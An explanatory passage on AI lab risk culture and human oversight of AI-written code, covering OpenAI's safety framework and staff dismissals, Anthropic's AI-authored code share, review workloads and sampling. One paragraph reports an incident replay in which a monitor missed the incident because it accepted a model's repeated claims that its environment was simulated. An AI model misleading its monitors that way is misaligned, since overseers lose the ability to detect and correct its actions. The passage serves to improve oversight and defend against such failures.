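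In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with a Californian law. The framework's risk processes apply to models OpenAI has released and, for certain risks, to models it uses internally. They therefore largely exclude reviews during training, which the September guidelines address.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn shows how hard it is to judge a risk culture from a policy. One of the three had helped to lead the company's safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outside experts were still allowed. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according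 to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but staff who believed the letter would have become more cautious even if OpenAI was right. Anonymous surveys before and after the dismissals would have shown this change, though the written policy could have stayed the same.

### Whom to train when AI writes the code

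Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May. The company made that count itself, and it doesn't measure what share of the decisions Claude made. If the count is roughly right, a course that teaches engineers to write safer code would directly affect less than a fifth of the code Anthropic merges.

When models write code, the people whose practice matters most are those who decide what the models may do and what counts as good work. They include the engineers who build training environments, write standing instructions for coding models and set access permissions, as well as the reviewers who rule on warnings. A mistake by one of them can recur in thousands of changes, and a correction can spread just as widely without anyone having to remember it. However, a new version of the model may respond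 differently to the same instructions, so the team has to test them again.

People still do some of the code review, but there is more of it to do. Suppose an engineer used to review ten changes a week at an hour each. If people write as much code as before and AI writes four-fifths of the total, the engineer now has 50 changes to review in the same ten hours, or 12 minutes for each. In the code review experiment, even reviewers told to look for security faults missed nearly half of them. Reviewers may do better or worse on code written by AI, but careful reading alone is unlikely to be enough.

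Anthropic already uses automated tools to review changes to its infrastructure before they are merged. Such tools can have the same weaknesses as what they examine. When Anthropic replayed its worst incident, one type of monitor missed it because the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. Human investigators had made the same mistake in July. They corrected it by altering the evidence shown to the model and rerunning the model to see whether its behaviour changed.

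Human review is therefore likely to help most when engineers check something other than the model's explanation. They can check whether a supposedly sealed sandbox can reach the internet, whether anyone asked for a change, and whether the change's tests would fail if the code were wrong.

She can also examine a random sample of changes. If a team merges 500 changes a week and a tenth of them share a bad habit, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Over two weeks, the chance is 88%. But a single dangerous change among the 500 has only a 2% chance of being in that week's sample. To catch such changes, the team needs a rule that someone who knows what to look for reviews every change to a reward function or to a model's internet access.
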